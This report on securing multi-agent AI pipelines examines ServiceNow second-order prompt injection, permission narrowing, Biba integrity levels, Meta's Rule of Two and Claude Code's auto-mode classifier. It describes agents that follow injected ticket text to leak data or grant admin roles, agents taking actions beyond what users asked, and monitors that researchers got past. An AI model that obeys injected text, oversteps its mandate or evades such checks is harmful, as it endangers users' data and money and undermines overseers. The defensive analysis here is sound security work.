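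When the administrator had the first agent process this ticket, it followed the instructions in the description. Those instructions required changing a record, so the agent enlisted the record-management agent. The agents read a ticket that was off limits to the attacker and copied its contents into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give an attacker's account the administrator role and to email data out of the company.

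AppOmni calls this a second-order injection because the attacker never interacts with an agent. The attacker's text sits in an ordinary record until a user with higher privileges asks an agent to read it. Any field filled in by someone other than the agent's current user can contain an injection, and nearly every help desk ticket has such a field.

By default, the agents also ran with the permissions of the administrator who started the task, not those of the person who wrote the ticket, so the access rules that kept the attacker out of the other ticket did not stop the agents.

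### What ServiceNow changed

ServiceNow replied that the system works as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risk more clearly (The Hacker News, 2025). It also emailed its customers, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*.

ServiceNow treated another of Costello's discoveries very differently. In October 2025 he reported a flaw that let an outsider impersonate a user without logging in. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow Patches Critical AI Platform Flaw Allowing Unauthenticated User Impersonation* (2026) reports that ServiceNow fixed it for most of the customers it hosts by the end of that month. The difference makes some sense, because customers buy specialised agents so that the agents can work together, whereas no customer needs the impersonation flaw.

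That left customers to protect themselves. AppOmni advises them to:

- run any tool that can change records or send email in supervised mode, where the user reviews each action first
- leave off a setting that makes all of an agent's tools run autonomously if one of them does (it is off by default)
- split the agents into teams, each with only the agents that one task requires
- monitor agents for actions that don't fit their original task

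Putting agents on separate teams is probably the most dependable of these measures, because it keeps an agent from finding and recruiting the record-management agent even if nobody notices the attack. Supervised mode works only if the administrator reads the request carefully. Costello nevertheless told AdExchanger that putting a person in the loop was the only real fix, though he conceded that it would undercut the automation. He also wanted ServiceNow to leave discovery off until a customer turns it on.

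In early 2026 AdExchanger reported that agent discovery was still on by default, and nobody seems to have reported a change since. ServiceNow has added other controls. In April it demonstrated a tool that alerts an administrator to an injection, shows which systems it could affect and disables the agent. Release was planned for August, according to TechTarget's *ServiceNow reintroduces itself as an AI 'security company'*. In October it announced AI Passport, a signed credential that records what an agent may do. Help Net Security's *ServiceNow gives AI agents a passport* (2026) describes permissions that narrow at each step when third-party agents delegate work. Narrowing permissions comes closer to fixing the cause, but it is unclear whether AI Passport will also restrict ServiceNow's own agents when they discover one another.

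### The confused deputy

Costello's attack is a new version of an old problem. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) describes the standard example, in which a compiler had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory that also contained the billing file. A user who had no access to that file named it as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

A confused deputy is an agent that uses its permissions for a requester who lacks them. Whether the ServiceNow case involves one depends on who counts as the requester. The ticket's author had no right to read the other ticket, and the ticket-reading agent had no tool for updating records, so the case qualifies if either of them is the requester. It doesn't qualify if the requester is the administrator, who had permission to do everything the agents did.

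Many access checks look only at the user who started the task. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) also defines the problem in terms of that user, with the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent can open the salary database and the employee can't, so a check that compares their permissions would catch the problem. The same check would have allowed Costello's attack, because the user was an administrator.

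The stronger agent complied because it treated the lower-privilege agent's request as authorised. Reid and colleagues explain that language models tend to trust upstream input because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of the person giving instructions. A message from another agent reaches the model as text, much as a user's message does, but it proves only that the other agent sent it. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend checking authority again at every privileged action.

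*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure in an example involving an inbox of invoices. A user authorises an orchestrator only to summarise the invoices. One email requests a payment, and the orchestrator passes the request to a finance subagent without mentioning that its own task was read-only. The payment service accepts the request because the subagent has a valid credential. The service can identify the agent making the call, but it has no way to detect that an email prompted it.

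Surapani and colleagues conclude that a system needs one record of who passed authority to whom and another of where each piece of content came from. The system should check both before a tool runs.

### Permissions that narrow along the chain

The record of authority supports a simple rule: an action is allowed only if the user and every agent on the path to it have permission for it. If *U* is the set of actions the user may take, and *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the sets for the agents on the path, the effective permission is the intersection of all the sets:

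*E* = *U* ∩ *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ

Adding an agent to the path can shrink this set but never enlarge it, so an agent gains nothing by recruiting a stronger one.

Suppose a clerk in the finance department starts the invoice pipeline. The payments that each party may make or request are:

| Party | Payments allowed |
|---|---|
| Clerk (*U*) | Up to $10,000 |
| Orchestrator (*O*) | Up to $8,000 |
| Payment agent (*P*) | Up to $5,000 |
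| Reader (*R*) | None |

If the clerk's task goes through the orchestrator to the payment agent, the effective permission is *U* ∩ *O* ∩ *P*, which allows payments up to $5,000. If the reader obeys an instruction in an email and asks the payment agent for a transfer, the path is clerk, reader, payment agent. The harness refuses because *U* ∩ *R* ∩ *P* contains no payments, even though the clerk and the payment agent each have permission to make the transfer.

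The sets have to include actions that an agent may request as well as those it can carry out. The orchestrator has no tool for sending money, so if its set contained only its own tools, *U* ∩ *O* ∩ *P* would contain no payments and the pipeline could never pay anyone. A designer could solve this by giving the orchestrator a payment tool, but then a hijacked orchestrator could send money directly. It is safer to give the orchestrator a mandate that only the payment agent can use.

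AWS's rule of applying the lowest tier in a chain is a rougher version of the same idea. Suppose one agent can read payroll records and another can send payments, and both are in T3. The lowest tier is T3, so the first agent could still use the second one's permission to send payments. Intersecting their permissions would prevent this, because they have none in common.

In the ServiceNow test, the administrator could do everything, the ticket-reading agent could only read, and the record-management agent could read and write. If the agents had been limited to the permissions all three shared, they could only have read, so they could not have copied anything into the attacker's ticket. They could still have opened the restricted ticket, but the attacker could not have seen its contents.

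This works only if the path includes every agent whose output led to the request. In Now Assist, a background component assigns tasks. If the platform recorded the path as running from the administrator to the background component to the record-management agent, the calculation would leave out the ticket-reading agent and the update would go through.

The intersection can also include the permissions of the people who will see an answer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) describes a finance chief whose agent answers questions in a group chat. The agent can look up salaries because the finance chief can, and it might reveal them to everyone in the chat. It should use only data that all the members are allowed to see, but the paper notes that no standard method for this exists.

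*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, requires that an agent never delegate more permissions than it has. This rule is hard to enforce across many services. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that services lack a common vocabulary for permissions. If one service has a permission called "pay invoices" and another has one called "transfers: write", software can't tell which is narrower.

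South describes two ways to pass on a narrower permission. An agent can ask a central server for a restricted credential for its subagent, which makes the credential easier to withdraw but adds a delay. Or the agent can add restrictions to its own credential without contacting anyone, for example by limiting it to a single invoice. That is faster, but South regards withdrawing such a credential further down the chain as a largely unsolved problem. One precaution is to limit the number of uses, for example to one payment, so that the credential can't be used to pay a fraudster twice.

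The intersection does not stop the $4,800 fraudulent invoice, because the clerk, the orchestrator and the payment agent are all allowed to make or request payments of that size, and each does its normal job. To catch the fraud, the harness has to check where the account number came from.

### Trust that falls with the input

In 1977 the American computer scientist Kenneth Biba described several policies for protecting the integrity of data. Military systems at the time were mainly designed to keep secrets from flowing down to people without clearance. Biba's concern was the reverse, that unreliable data could flow up into programs that people relied on. His strictest policy forbids a program to read anything less trustworthy than itself. A more practical one, the low-water-mark policy, lets the program read the data but lowers its level afterwards:

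new level = min(current level, level of the data it read)

Anything the program writes next gets at most this new level, so an output is never trusted more than the least trusted input that shaped it.

Suppose the company assigns level 3 to its supplier register and purchase orders, level 2 to messages from employees, and level 1 to anything an outsider can write. The orchestrator starts at level 3, and the harness releases a payment without a person's approval only if the request is at level 3.

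A supplier then emails to ask why an invoice is late, and the orchestrator opens the email. The orchestrator's level falls to min(3, 1) = 1. The next payment it assigns is also at level 1, so the harness holds it for a person to review. This happens even if the orchestrator has a clean record and the email is harmless, because the harness can't detect whether something in the email influenced the request.

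The drop lasts as long as the email stays in the orchestrator's context. If one session handles 50 invoices and the orchestrator opens an email while working on the first, the drop applies to all 50. If each invoice gets its own session, it applies only to the first. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), which has a similar aim, proposes rechecking an agent's authority when something goes wrong elsewhere in its chain, even if its credential is still valid, and containing the affected branch without restricting unrelated ones.

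Unlike the AWS and Cloud Security Alliance tiers, which depend on an agent's past conduct, a tier of this kind changes within seconds and doesn't measure the agent's quality. A company could use both, with the agent's record setting its highest possible tier and its inputs determining its current tier.

Biba's rule is strict when applied to a whole pipeline. The reader opens every email, so every form it fills in is at level 1. The orchestrator and the payment agent read the forms and drop to level 1 too, so a person ends up approving every payment. The validator can't help because it also opens the email, which puts its approval at level 1.

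The company therefore needs a safe way to raise the level of a piece of data, which security engineers call endorsement. In the invoice pipeline, ordinary code could do most of this:

- The reader extracts only the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount.
- The harness finds the supplier in the register and takes the account number from there, ignoring any number in the email.
- It accepts the amount only if it matches an open purchase order.

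The account number is now at level 3 because it comes from the register, and the purchase order confirms the amount. The fraudster's account number never reaches the payment agent. A supplier who really has changed banks has to wait until a person updates the register.

In the ServiceNow test, a user with few permissions wrote the ticket's description. Under this rule, the ticket-reading agent would have dropped to that user's level when it read the description. Its request to the record-management agent would have had the same low level, so the platform could have held the update for approval. This works only if the platform labels each field with the person who wrote it.

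### Keeping the orchestrator away from the email

An orchestrator that never reads untrusted text doesn't have to drop a level. In 2023 Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, proposed a design with two language models. The privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but receives only the user's request and other trusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as SUMMARY-1. The privileged model can have the software show SUMMARY-1 to the user, but never receives its contents.

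In the invoice pipeline, the reader would be the quarantined model and the orchestrator would be the privileged one. The orchestrator would issue "pay AMOUNT-1 to ACCOUNT-1", and the software would fill in the values. An email telling agents to delete the payment log would have no effect, because the reader can't delete anything and the orchestrator, which assigns work, would never see the email. Reid and colleagues recommend a version of this to protect privacy, in which agents handle placeholders and a trusted component checks each one before substituting the real data.

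The design controls which actions happen but doesn't ensure that the values in them are right. If the email contains a fraudster's account number, ACCOUNT-1 refers to the fraudster's account, and the orchestrator will order a payment to it without seeing the number.

CaMeL, a design published in 2025, addresses this gap. The planning model writes its plan as a short program before anything reads the untrusted data. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Reid and colleagues call this "plan-as-code" and describe how the interpreter blocks data from flowing to unauthorised destinations. The company could add a rule that no payment may go to an account number that originated in an email. The interpreter would then trace ACCOUNT-1 to the reader and stop the transfer. This applies Biba's principle to individual values, so one doubtful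 account number doesn't lower the level of everything else.

The protection makes the pipeline less flexible, because the planner has to write the program before the pipeline reads the emails. The planner can include branches for an invoice, a reminder and a credit note. If a supplier writes that one delivery was damaged and proposes to split the bill, the program may have no branch for that, and a person has to take over. The planner can't write a program at all for a request such as "do whatever this email asks", because the plan would have to come from the email. The designs therefore suit repetitive work like paying invoices better than open-ended work like answering a manager's correspondence.

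Costello's ticket-reading agent is easy to restrict. If its only job is to sort tickets, the platform could accept only a category from a fixed list as its output. A hostile ticket could still cause the agent to misfile it, but the agent couldn't ask another agent for help. A free-text summary is safe to show to a person, though it may mislead them, but it isn't safe to pass to an agent with more power.

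### Meta's Rule of Two

Many companies will not rebuild their agents around an interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October 2025, offers a test that they can apply to agents they already have. It asks whether an agent:

- processes untrusted input
- has access to sensitive systems or private data
- can change state or communicate externally

An agent should have at most two of these properties in one session. If it needs all three and can't start again with a fresh context, it should run only under supervision, through a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation" (wording reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two*).

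Meta's rule builds on Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), which warned against combining private data, untrusted content and external communication because the combination lets an attacker steal data. Meta's rule also covers damage inside the company, such as a changed record or an unauthorised payment.

Under the rule, the record-management agent in Costello's test would have needed supervision, as AppOmni also recommends, because it could read tickets written by strangers, access confidential records and change them. The ticket-reading agent would have passed because it could not change records itself, but it gained that ability once it could act through the record-management agent.

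A company therefore has to apply the rule to everything an agent can reach through others. The invoice pipeline shows how easily a check of each agent separately can mislead:

| Agent | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Supplier emails | None beyond the inbox | Fills in the form |
| Orchestrator | Only through the form | None | Assigns work |
| Payment agent | Only through the form | The bank account | Sends money |
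| Validator | The original email | The supplier register and past payments | Its verdict releases the money |

Biba's rule supports treating the form as untrusted because its contents came from an email, which would give the payment agent all three properties. If the form counted as trusted because a colleague filled it in, the agent would have only two and would be allowed to run alone. Biba's rule also rules out the validator as the "reliable means of validation", because the validator has read the same email. A check against the supplier register in ordinary code would qualify, at least for the account number.

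Willison welcomed outside attention to the problem but objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as "safe". In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), he argued that this pair can do harm even without access to anything private. For example, an agent that reads public comments and edits a company's website could be tricked into posting a fraudster's phone number on the contact page. He added that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

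One of the rule's authors accepted the objection, changed the diagram, and explained that the rule is a minimum for preventing the worst effects of prompt injection and that meeting it does not make an agent secure. That defence is fair, but a company that reads only the rule's name could easily assume that two out of three makes an agent secure.

The rule also has to cover the memory an agent keeps between sessions. If "change state" covers only outside systems, an agent could read a hostile email in one session, save a note about it, and act on the note in the next. The second session would appear to contain no untrusted input. Origin labels on memory notes would prevent this if they included the email's trust level and the harness lowered the agent's level again when the agent read the note.

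## Claude Code's permission system: which actions reach a human reviewer

A coding agent can easily have all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, since it reads text from the internet, has access to private code and can change files. It may also take hundreds of actions a day, more than its user can check carefully. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for approval before most actions that could change something. In 2026 Anthropic added "auto mode", in which a second model decides whether to allow most of these actions.

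### How Claude Code sorts actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes three tiers of action. The first covers tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and actions the user has approved in advance with a rule. These always run. The second covers edits to files inside the project, which run without a check because developers keep earlier versions and can undo a bad edit. The third covers everything else, including most operating system commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the creation of subagents. A model that Anthropic calls the classifier decides whether each action in this tier may run.

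Users can also choose Manual mode and make the decisions themselves. The current documentation, Anthropic's *Permission modes*, lists many exceptions, but these are the main differences:

| Action | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the project | Runs | Runs |
| Edit an ordinary file in the project | A person approves | Runs |
| Run a command that could change something | A person approves | The classifier decides |
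| Do something the user has marked "ask" | A person approves | A person approves |
| Do something the user has marked "deny" | Never runs | Never runs |

By default, the classifier should block Claude from releasing to live systems, mass-deleting cloud storage or sending sensitive data to outsiders. The user can lift some of these blocks by naming the exact action. The classifier should also stop Claude from approving its own code changes or merging changes that no person has approved, which applies separation of duties to an AI agent.

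When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets a reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and a person has to decide. In an unattended run there is nobody to ask, so the blocked action doesn't run and Claude continues with the rest of its work.

A user can also tell Claude not to deploy anything before a review, and the classifier will treat this as a limit. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to fit the model's context, and the limit can disappear along with the message that set it. For limits that must hold, Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule, which, like AWS's Cedar rules, works outside the model.

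Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and by November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists the later change among its corrections. A software update could therefore remove most advance human approval at a company that had never chosen a mode. Administrators can prevent this by locking the mode for everyone.

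### What the classifier reads

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length, but only about actions the first flagged.

Both stages receive the user's messages and the actions Claude has taken, but not Claude's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that Claude can't persuade the classifier to allow something dangerous, and the results because they may contain hidden instructions. A separate filter scans the results before Claude reads them and adds a warning if they look hostile.

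The invoice pipeline's validator lacks this protection because it has to open the same email as the reader. A classifier like Anthropic's would never see the email, so the fraudster couldn't address it directly. But the classifier also couldn't tell whether an account number came from the email or the supplier register. Anthropic accepts a similar limitation. If Claude cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked up the job number or made it up.

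### When work passes to a subagent

In auto mode, the classifier checks a subagent's work at three points:

- **Before it starts.** The classifier reviews the task that the orchestrator wants to assign, and can refuse it. Inside the subagent, the orchestrator's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so an unauthorised task would look authorised from then on.
- **While it works.** Each action goes through the same tiers as the orchestrator's actions. The subagent can't use a more permissive mode of its own.
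- **When it finishes.** The classifier reviews the subagent's actions and report before the orchestrator reads the report, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it.

The first check might have stopped the ServiceNow attack, in which a ticket-reading agent recruited a stronger agent for a job that its user hadn't requested. The last check is weaker because the orchestrator still receives the report, with a warning attached, if the classifier finds a problem. A warning may not be enough, since TrustFork's orchestrators often kept following a bad answer after another subagent had contradicted it. The last check also happens after the subagent has finished acting, so only the earlier checks could have prevented any damage.

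### Anthropic's figures for the classifier

Anthropic published three results in March:

| Test cases | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' work | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Allowed 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Allowed 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday use, but it is based on only about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

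In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, if a user asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, Claude might try to overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier would detect the overwrite but treat the vague request as permission for it.

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions the classifier would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and block about 400 harmless ones, or nearly five false alarms for each correct block. That many false alarms would soon exhaust a human reviewer, but here most of the burden falls on the agent, which has to find another way to do its work.

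Cursor, another coding tool, uses a similar reviewing model. Cursor's *Auto-review* reports that the model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Neither figure measures how often the model's decisions are right.

### Tests by other people

Outside tests have produced less favourable figures than Anthropic's own. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, where the goal was clear but the user hadn't specified exactly what Claude could change. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. Among the 160 actions the classifier itself reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the excessive ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

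Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81% miss rate and Anthropic's 17% to the difference in workload. Their requests target the classifier's known difficulty with consent, so ordinary users should see fewer misses. They also ran the test before Anthropic's later improvements. Even so, a company whose staff often write vague requests should expect a miss rate above 17%.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several approval systems on 682 coding tasks with built-in dangers. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks with no approval system and 14.8% under auto mode, though the two setups used different harnesses. The study also ran auto mode with an agent and a classifier from other developers, so the result applies to the design more than to Anthropic's product.

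Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, reduced the harm to 6.7%, though they have an interest in its success. Caper first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and shows a model what changed. The same command to remove temporary files could delete only those files in one project but delete the source code in another. An approver who sees only the command, whether a model or a person, can't tell which will happen.

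Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also describes outside tests that the company commissioned. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried 72 hidden-instruction scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. However, Anthropic's latest models gave in to only 0.09% of attacks on average even with the permission checks off, so this test provides little evidence about what auto mode adds.

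Willison (2026) responded that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (2026) reports that Rehberger, an outside researcher, got past auto mode in three of five runs that August. The sample is small, but it shows that some risk remains despite zero successes in 720 attempts.

### What human reviewers catch

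Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests according to Anthropic's March post, and 97% according to its August one. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

Anthropic therefore tested reviewers directly. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not for what. They rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The full breakdown follows from Anthropic's totals:

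| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command, the testers would have caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. The testers did worse on those commands than on the rest.

The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how often either reviewer rejected harmless requests in this experiment, which matters because a reviewer who rejected everything would have caught all 1,053 commands.

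Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have chosen Manual for riskier work.

### Fatigue and automation bias

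Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Part of this drop may come from differences between testers, since people who click through requests quickly would be more likely to reach 50.

Even early in the session, the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Another likely cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure. It also cites research showing that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see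 it.

Sending reviewers fewer requests reduces their fatigue, but a reviewer who trusts the agent too much needs independent evidence, such as the account number from the supplier register.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people who don't work in software as they supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. In another group, a model reviewed the actions first and referred all seven to the participants, who blocked only 53.9%. Detecting a questionable action is therefore of limited use if the person deciding approves it anyway.

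Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which they might have wanted even though nobody had asked for it. The requests were also easier to judge than the ones in Anthropic's study, because Yan described each action in plain language and more than a third of the actions went too far, while Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous command in an entire coding session.

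Uninformative requests also contribute to damage in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without its effect on the files.

### The cost of 400 requests a day

If an agent sends its user 400 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to check properly, checking them all takes 200 minutes. If the user approves 97% of them, the user spends 194 of those minutes checking requests they approve.

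Few developers will spend more than three hours a day reviewing permission requests. A user who has 20 minutes for 400 requests can give each one three seconds. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per action when they approved every one, and at that speed all 400 would take 53 minutes. If the software asked only about the 40 most consequential actions, the user would have 30 seconds for each.

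*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a human reviewer can make a system less safe. It compares a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. A malicious action is more likely to get through the second system, because the reviewer has become used to clicking "approve". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that attackers could also exploit reviewers' fatigue.

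People seem to engage more with larger decisions. When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permission requests. Many of those users may just want a different plan, but they must have read enough of it to object. A company could ask for approval of a plan and then require a second approval only for steps that go beyond it or can't be undone.

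### How oversight changes with experience

In February 2026, before it introduced auto mode, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of how people supervise Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, that share rose to above 40%, and interruptions rose from about 5% of work steps to about 9%.

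Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. But this requires someone to be watching, and an interruption can come too late to prevent an action that takes less than a second. The study also found that Claude stopped to check with its user more often on complex tasks.

More automatic approval may not mean more trust. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), available from The Greek Courier, acknowledges that some users may be changing a default setting they never liked. People who disliked giving an agent autonomy may also have stopped using the product before their 750th session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval can come from habit, tiredness or pressure to finish. These figures therefore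 measure how much permission people give Claude but are poor evidence of how far people believe its output.

### Setting autonomy for each type of action

Claude Code's tiers suit software development, where version control makes most edits easy to undo. A finance department needs different ones. One scheme, written for security teams, sorts actions into five classes: read, write, send, spend and delete. For each class, the company then chooses one of five levels of autonomy:

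1. A person does the work.
2. The agent drafts, and a person acts.
3. The agent acts after a person approves.
4. The agent acts within limits, and a person handles exceptions.
5. The agent acts alone, and a person audits the work later.

The Cloud Security Alliance promotes a whole agent from one level to the next. Under this scheme, one agent can have a different level for each class of action. The invoice pipeline could use these settings:

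| Class | Action | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The validator opens a purchase order | 5 |
| Write | The reader fills in an invoice form | 5 |
| Write | An agent changes a supplier's bank details in the register | 1 |
| Send | The reader answers a supplier's question | 3 |
| Spend | The payment agent pays up to $5,000 to a registered account for a matching purchase order | 4 |
| Spend | The payment agent makes any other payment | 3 |
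| Delete | An agent removes an entry from the payment log | 1 |

The two "write" rows show that the classes are too coarse by themselves. Someone can easily restore the old bank details in the register, but can't easily recover money already sent to the new account. The chief product officer of Basware, which sells invoicing software, likewise argues in TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy* that an agent may need to read a supplier's record, but that this doesn't justify letting it change the bank details.

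Permissions in this scheme also expire: on a set date, any class above level 3 drops back to level 3 until a named person renews it. Four agents with five classes each have at most 20 settings, so renewing them twice a year takes at most 40 decisions, few enough for someone to look at the evidence for each. An expiry date would have helped in the joint guidance's example of a procurement agent whose access nobody reviewed after its first day.

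In Yan's experiment, a third group used such a scheme, setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action: spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They then blocked only 39.6% of the actions that went beyond the task, a smaller share than people who had set no rules. The groups were small, and recruitment for this one continued after random assignment had ended, but the result suggests that a company gains little from rules that nearly all require approval.

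### Decisions that still need a person

An action warrants a person's approval in advance if the company can't undo it, a mistake would be expensive, or untrusted input has shaped the decision. The first two conditions match Singapore's official guidance, and the third reflects the ServiceNow attack.

Taken literally, these conditions would send every payment in the invoice pipeline to a person, because bank transfers are hard to reverse and every invoice arrives by email. Before any payment can skip review, the company has to reduce the risk with ordinary code. A payment can go out without a person's approval if the account number comes from the supplier register, the amount matches a purchase order, and both the payment and the daily total are below a limit. The email then has little influence over the payment, and the possible loss is small.

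Suppose this covers 95% of the 50 daily transfers. A person then reviews the other two or three, which would include payments to new accounts, payments above the limit and invoices with no matching order. At six minutes each, the reviews take about 15 minutes a day instead of five hours.

The reviewer needs to see the account number in the register, the number on the invoice, and why the software stopped the payment. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether an action can be undone. A request that shows only the supplier's name and an "approve" button would repeat the problem with the coding agents, whose users saw a command but not its effect.

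### Whether a model can replace the reviewer

The main objection to auto mode is that one model now approves another's actions, and no person sees most of them. By default, the classifier is a Claude model checking a Claude agent, and models from the same developer tend to make similar mistakes. An attacker who finds an action that the classifier wrongly allows may be able to use it against many companies at once, whereas human reviewers differ in what they allow.

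Anthropic replies that the human check had largely stopped working. Besides the 13.6% result, it reports that a quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission requests switched off. Auto mode gives those users a check they didn't have, and the experiment suggests that it is a large improvement for people who click "approve" by habit.

The reply is less convincing for people who review carefully. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for them, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment compared the classifier with tired or inattentive reviewers of technical commands, not with a clerk who checks three unusual payments a day against a supplier register. There is no reason to expect that clerk to miss 86% of the bad payments.

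A classifier also can't be held responsible for approving a payment, as a clerk can. Responsibility has to rest with whoever chose the limit and the rules, so the company should record that person's name before the first payment goes out.
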